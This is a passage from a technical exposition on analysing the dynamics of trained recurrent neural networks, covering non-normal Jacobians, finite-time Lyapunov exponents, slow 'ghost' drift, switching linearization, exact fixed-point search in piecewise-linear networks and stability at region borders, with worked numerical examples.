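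Freezing the memory also removes its effects from the Jacobian. At the frozen fixed points, the largest eigenvalue modulus had a median of 0.15, which corresponds to a time constant of half a tick. Yet the network uses information from all 50 ticks, because its memory hardly fades. When Hannagan held the neurons' activity constant after tick 10 or 20 and let the memory keep accumulating it, accuracy fell from 73 percent to 2 or 3 percent. Feeding the original states to the memory in random order did not lower accuracy. The network's answer therefore depends on the range of states along the path, which no single fixed point can represent. These results come from one trained network and one kind of task.

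### Disturbances that grow before they fade

Eigenvalues as small as 0.15 suggest that every disturbance shrinks at once. But the largest singular value of a Jacobian, which is the greatest factor by which one step can lengthen a disturbance, had a median of 3.2 and reached 74. A matrix can have small eigenvalues and large singular values if it is non-normal, meaning that it has no complete set of perpendicular eigenvectors. For example, let

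δ₁(t+1) = 0.15δ₁(t) + 3.2δ₂(t)

δ₂(t+1) = 0.15δ₂(t)

Both eigenvalues are 0.15. A disturbance of length 1 in δ₁ shrinks to 0.15 in one step. The same disturbance in δ₂ first grows to 3.2, because δ₂ feeds into δ₁, and then falls to 0.96 and 0.22 in the next two steps.

The Hartman–Grobman theorem still applies at such a fixed point, but the initial growth limits how large a disturbance the linear equations can describe accurately. If the equations are accurate within a distance of 1 from the fixed point, a disturbance in the direction of greatest growth has to start below 0.31 to stay in that range. With a singular value of 74, it has to start below 0.014.

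Random disturbances are a poor test of this growth. In Hannagan's network they shrank to about 7% of their original length on average, because only a few of the 4,096 directions stretch much. When Hannagan pushed the state along the most-stretched direction at 32 fixed points, the disturbance grew by a median factor of 2.7, matching the singular values. The largest singular value at a fixed point is therefore worth calculating along with the eigenvalues.

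No disturbance grew when the recurrent part was untrained, even with the same image features. The growth was also absent from a smaller network trained on handwritten digits, and appeared at only about a tenth of the fixed points in one trained on small colour photographs. Its function is unclear. To test whether it explains a wave of activity that travels across the neurons, Hannagan ordered the neurons by their place in the chain implied by the Jacobian. This order did not match the timing of their activity (rank correlation −0.08), probably because the Jacobian is different at every tick.

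### Multiplying the Jacobians along a path

To follow a small disturbance through changing Jacobians, we multiply them in the order in which the path meets them. If Mₜ is the Jacobian at step t, then after m steps

δ(m+1) = Mₘ ... M₂M₁δ(1)

Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, defines the growth rates through the singular values σᵢ of this product. Over m steps they are

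(1/m) ln σᵢ

As m grows without limit, they become the Lyapunov exponents. At a finite m they are finite-time growth rates.

Two steps are enough to show why we cannot simply look at each Jacobian's eigenvalues. With semicolons between rows, let

M₁ = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5]

M₂ = [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5]

M₂M₁ = [0.25, 1; 1, 4.25]

Both eigenvalues of each Jacobian are 0.5, but a disturbance can still grow over two steps. The disturbance (0, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) and then (1, 4.25), whereas the eigenvalues might suggest that it would shrink to a quarter of its size. The singular values of the product of the two Jacobians are 4.49 and 0.014, which give growth rates of 0.75 and −2.14 per step. If the path kept alternating between these two Jacobians, the disturbance would grow without limit.

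In a long product of Jacobians, almost every disturbance turns towards the fastest-growing direction, which hides the other growth rates. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, avoid this by following a set of perpendicular disturbances. They regularly make the disturbances perpendicular again and reset their lengths to 1, then average the logarithms of the stretching factors to get the rates. They also discard the start of each run. This suits ongoing chaotic activity, but not a task that the network completes before it settles.

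If the states a network visits follow a single long-run distribution, then under mild conditions the rates converge to the same long-run values for almost all trajectories. Clark, working with the AI models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, has derived the full set of long-run rates for large networks with random connections. For trained networks, the rates still have to be computed numerically, and a short task may end long before they converge. Finite-time rates depend on the starting state, the input and the number of steps.

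*On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) averages the growth and decay rates of trained networks over ten input sequences of 100 steps each. A pattern that decays at 0.001 per step loses only 10 percent in 100 steps, so it is hard to distinguish from one that lasts forever. Growth under one input can also cancel out decay under another in the average.

The same approach shows how a network responds to changes in its input. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, let κ be a feature of the input u, such as the strength of the motion signal, and a the change in activity per unit change in κ. Then

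da/dt = J(x(t))a + B du/dκ

where B contains the input weights and a starts at zero. In a network trained on a context-dependent decision task, they found that differences caused by the irrelevant input became compressed over the trial. This agrees with the selection vector but does not require the state to be near a line attractor. It covers only small changes in the input, however. A larger change could send the network to a different choice.

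### What growth rates reveal about slow drift

As in the networks that store an angle, growth rates show whether neighbouring states separate, not whether they move. Over a time T, the gap between two states a moment apart on the same path grows at the rate

(1/T) ln(final speed/initial speed)

The ghost dx/dt = 0.0001 + x² has a speed of 0.0002 at both x = −0.01 and x = 0.01, so the average growth rate over the 157 time units between them is exactly zero, as on a perfect line attractor. The average is −0.009 over the first half of the passage and +0.009 over the second, so comparing shorter windows can expose the ghost.

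*Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) proposes using limit cycles to keep training signals from vanishing or exploding, because the long-run growth rate along a limit cycle is zero.

A rate near zero doesn't show whether a fixed point is stable. For example, dx/dt = −x³ has a stable fixed point at 0, but the rate along a path starting from 0.1 approaches zero over time. It averages −0.016 over 100 time units and −0.0008 over 10,000.

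Differences between growth rates are more informative. *Characterizing two-timescale nonlinear dynamics using finite-time Lyapunov exponents and vectors* (Mease, Topcu and colleagues, 2008) uses them to find slow manifolds away from any fixed point. If some directions shrink or stretch quickly while the others barely change, the velocity at a state on the manifold must lie within the slow directions. The method solves for states that meet this condition. Unlike spectral submanifolds, it does not need a fixed point. It can also find manifolds that repel in some directions, which long simulations would miss. But the gap between fast and slow rates has to persist throughout the region, and the time window has to be long enough for the directions to converge.

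Even then, movement along the manifold may be fast, as Mease and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone searching for memories therefore also has to measure the speed.

Growth rates are also useful for finding boundaries. In the decision network, Marraffa and colleagues calculated the largest growth rate for each starting state across a plane and found ridges of high growth along the states that lead to an unstable fixed point.

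### Learning where to linearize

A list of fixed points does not specify which one to use for a given state. Smith and colleagues train an additional network, E, to choose. For each state a, it returns an expansion point e, around which a switching model linearizes the original network:

e(t) = E(a(t−1))

a(t) = e(t) + J(e(t))[a(t−1) − e(t)] + B(e(t))[u(t) − u*]

J and B are the original network's Jacobians with respect to its state and its input, and u* is a reference input, usually zero. Every matrix here comes from the original network, whereas switching models fitted to recordings learn a separate matrix for each discrete state.

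Smith and colleagues train both networks together. They penalize task errors by the original network and by the switching model, differences between the two models' states, and any movement of the original network when it starts at an expansion point.

They tested the method on the three-bit memory task, the context-dependent task and recordings from a monkey's motor cortex. On the two artificial tasks, the switching model ran freely for a full 25-step trial and still had a smaller average error than ordinary linearization, which restarted from the true state at every step. In the monkey data, which covered 202 neurons and 108 types of reaching movement, the model used the same linear system throughout every trial. That system's main rotation frequencies closely matched those that another method, jPCA, found in the activity of the jointly trained network.

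Joint training improves the fit but can change the network. On the three-bit task, the jointly trained networks had nearly neutral points where ordinary networks have saddles, even when training started from an ordinary network's trained weights. The switching model then describes the altered network rather than the original one. On the context-dependent task, the fixed points hardly changed.

Smith and colleagues remark that non-hyperbolic points have caused little trouble in practice, but they are referring to ordinary linearization. They accept that their own method could have the same theoretical weakness, but suggest that joint training may reduce it by favouring networks that linear models describe well. Trials of 25 steps test this only weakly, because small errors in a nearly neutral eigenvalue have much larger effects over longer times.

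The model's equation also assumes that each expansion point is an exact fixed point, so it leaves out the constant drift at a slow point. Training penalizes this drift but may not remove it. A model linearized this way at the centre of a ghost would indefinitely hold a value that the real network loses. The method does not bound these errors, so the only check is to compare the model with the full network for as long as the memory has to last.

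### Solving every linear region

In networks whose units have straight-line responses with thresholds, we can solve each linear region for its candidate fixed point and keep the candidate only if it lies inside. Each pattern of active and inactive units gives one region, so the network of two mutually inhibiting units has four:

| Active units | Candidate | w = 0.99 | w = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
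| Both | x₁ = x₂ = 1/(1 + w) | Valid | Valid |
| Unit 1 only | (1, 0) | Rejected, because unit 2 receives 0.01 | Valid |
| Unit 2 only | (0, 1) | Rejected, because unit 1 receives 0.01 | Valid |
| Neither | (0, 0) | Rejected, because both receive 1 | Rejected, because both receive 1 |

The search finds the one fixed point at w = 0.99 and all three at w = 1.01, with no starting states or tolerance to choose.

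The difficulty is the number of patterns, which doubles with every added unit. A network of 100 units has about 10³⁰. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, show that far fewer matter if the connection matrix has low rank. With rank R, all the fixed points lie in an R-dimensional subspace, which each unit's threshold cuts with a flat boundary. N boundaries divide the subspace into at most

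1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 + ... + C(N, R)

regions, where C(N, R) is the number of ways to choose R units from N. For 100 units, that is 5,051 regions at rank 2 and 166,751 at rank 3, but about 79 million at rank 5. The cost is polynomial in the number of units, but it rises steeply with rank.

In a rank-two network trained to remember an angle, the exact search found 17 fixed points. An approximate search given the same number of matrix inversions generally missed some. Pals and colleagues note that the approximate search can be faster in some networks, but in their experiments it failed to converge in others. They developed the exact search for networks fitted to neural recordings. It is guaranteed to find every fixed point of the fitted model with noise removed, but the brain may not have the same ones.

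Fixed points are also a starting point for mapping the rest of the dynamics. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* establishes chaos by finding points where the curves and surfaces that lead into saddles intersect those that lead out.

### Eigenvalues of one and borders between regions

The equations for a region have a unique solution unless the region's matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 in discrete time, or 0 in continuous time. With such an eigenvalue, the equations have either a continuum of solutions or none. Pals and colleagues equate this case with a line attractor, which is correct only if solutions exist inside the region and the other directions attract.

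The two-unit network shows both possibilities. At w = 1, its two equations coincide, which gives the line attractor. With weights of 1.01 and 1/1.01, they become x₁ + 1.01x₂ = 1 and x₁ + 1.01x₂ = 1.01, which have no common solution, so the state drifts. The slow eigenvalue is zero in both cases, so to tell them apart we have to check whether the equations have a solution. If they do, discarded terms cannot change the result, as they could for the two cubics, because the equations are exactly linear up to the border.

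At a fixed point exactly on a border, there is no single Jacobian. Simpson (2016), in *The stability of fixed points on switching manifolds of piecewise-smooth continuous maps*, explains that such a point can be unstable even if every eigenvalue on both sides has a modulus below 1. For example, let

x(t+1) = −0.3x(t) − 1.3[x(t)]₊ + y(t)

y(t+1) = −0.9x(t)

The origin lies on the border x = 0, and all the eigenvalues on both sides have modulus 0.95. But the state (1, 0.384) moves to (−1.216, −0.9), then to (−0.535, 1.095) and then to (1.255, 0.482), which is 1.255 times the starting state. It therefore grows by about a quarter every three steps.

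Conversely, Simpson shows that a fixed point on a border can be stable even though the equations on each side enlarge areas. *Aspects of Bifurcation Theory for Piecewise-Smooth, Continuous Systems* (2010) notes that border points can also be unstable in continuous time, even when every eigenvalue on both sides has a negative real part.

Training is unlikely to put a fixed point exactly on a border, but a fixed point close to a border has a similar problem. A small constant input would move the fixed point in the example into one region and make it stable, but disturbances much larger than its distance from the border could still grow.

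Ghosts behave differently at borders as well. In the equation

dx/dt = r + |x|

two fixed points merge and vanish as r rises through zero. Their eigenvalues are −1 and +1 right up to the merger, so they give no warning by approaching zero. For positive r, crossing from −1 to 1 takes 2 ln(1 + 1/r). With r = 0.0001 that is only 18 time units, compared with 312 for r + x². The crossing-time formula for smooth ghosts therefore does not carry over to networks with thresholds.

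### Fixed points as a skeleton

A network with hundreds of linear regions is hard to understand, even with an exact list of its fixed points. *From Redundancy to Minimality* simplifies such networks while keeping regions with different fixed points separate. It uses networks in which only some units have thresholds. Replacing a unit's threshold response with a straight line removes a border and merges the regions on either side. The procedure tries different sequences of replacements and abandons any that would merge two regions with different fixed points. It then retrains the simplified network, using the original as the teacher.

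The paper proves a lower limit on the number of regions and threshold units needed. If each region contains at most one fixed point, a network with nine fixed points needs at least nine regions. It therefore needs at least four threshold units, because three units have only eight patterns.

Starting with ten threshold units and then simplifying the network produced a minimal network more often than training a small one directly. On the three-bit memory task, the success rate rose from 29 to 78 percent. For a chaotic system with five fixed points it rose from 23 to 82 percent, but for one with nine it rose only from 3 to 8 percent.

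A network can have the right number of fixed points but in the wrong places. In Dadras, another chaotic system, the simplified networks reproduced the positions of only 22 percent of the fixed points, although the larger networks they came from had also missed some. The minimal three-bit networks recovered all the stable memories but only about 41 percent of the expected saddles.

The lower limit excludes continuous attractors and fixed points on region borders. At w = 1, the two-unit network has infinitely many fixed points in one region, so counting them does not show how many regions the network needs. The procedure may also merge any region without a fixed point, including one where a ghost holds a memory through slow passage. Retraining may restore the slow passage, but keeping the fixed points does not guarantee that.
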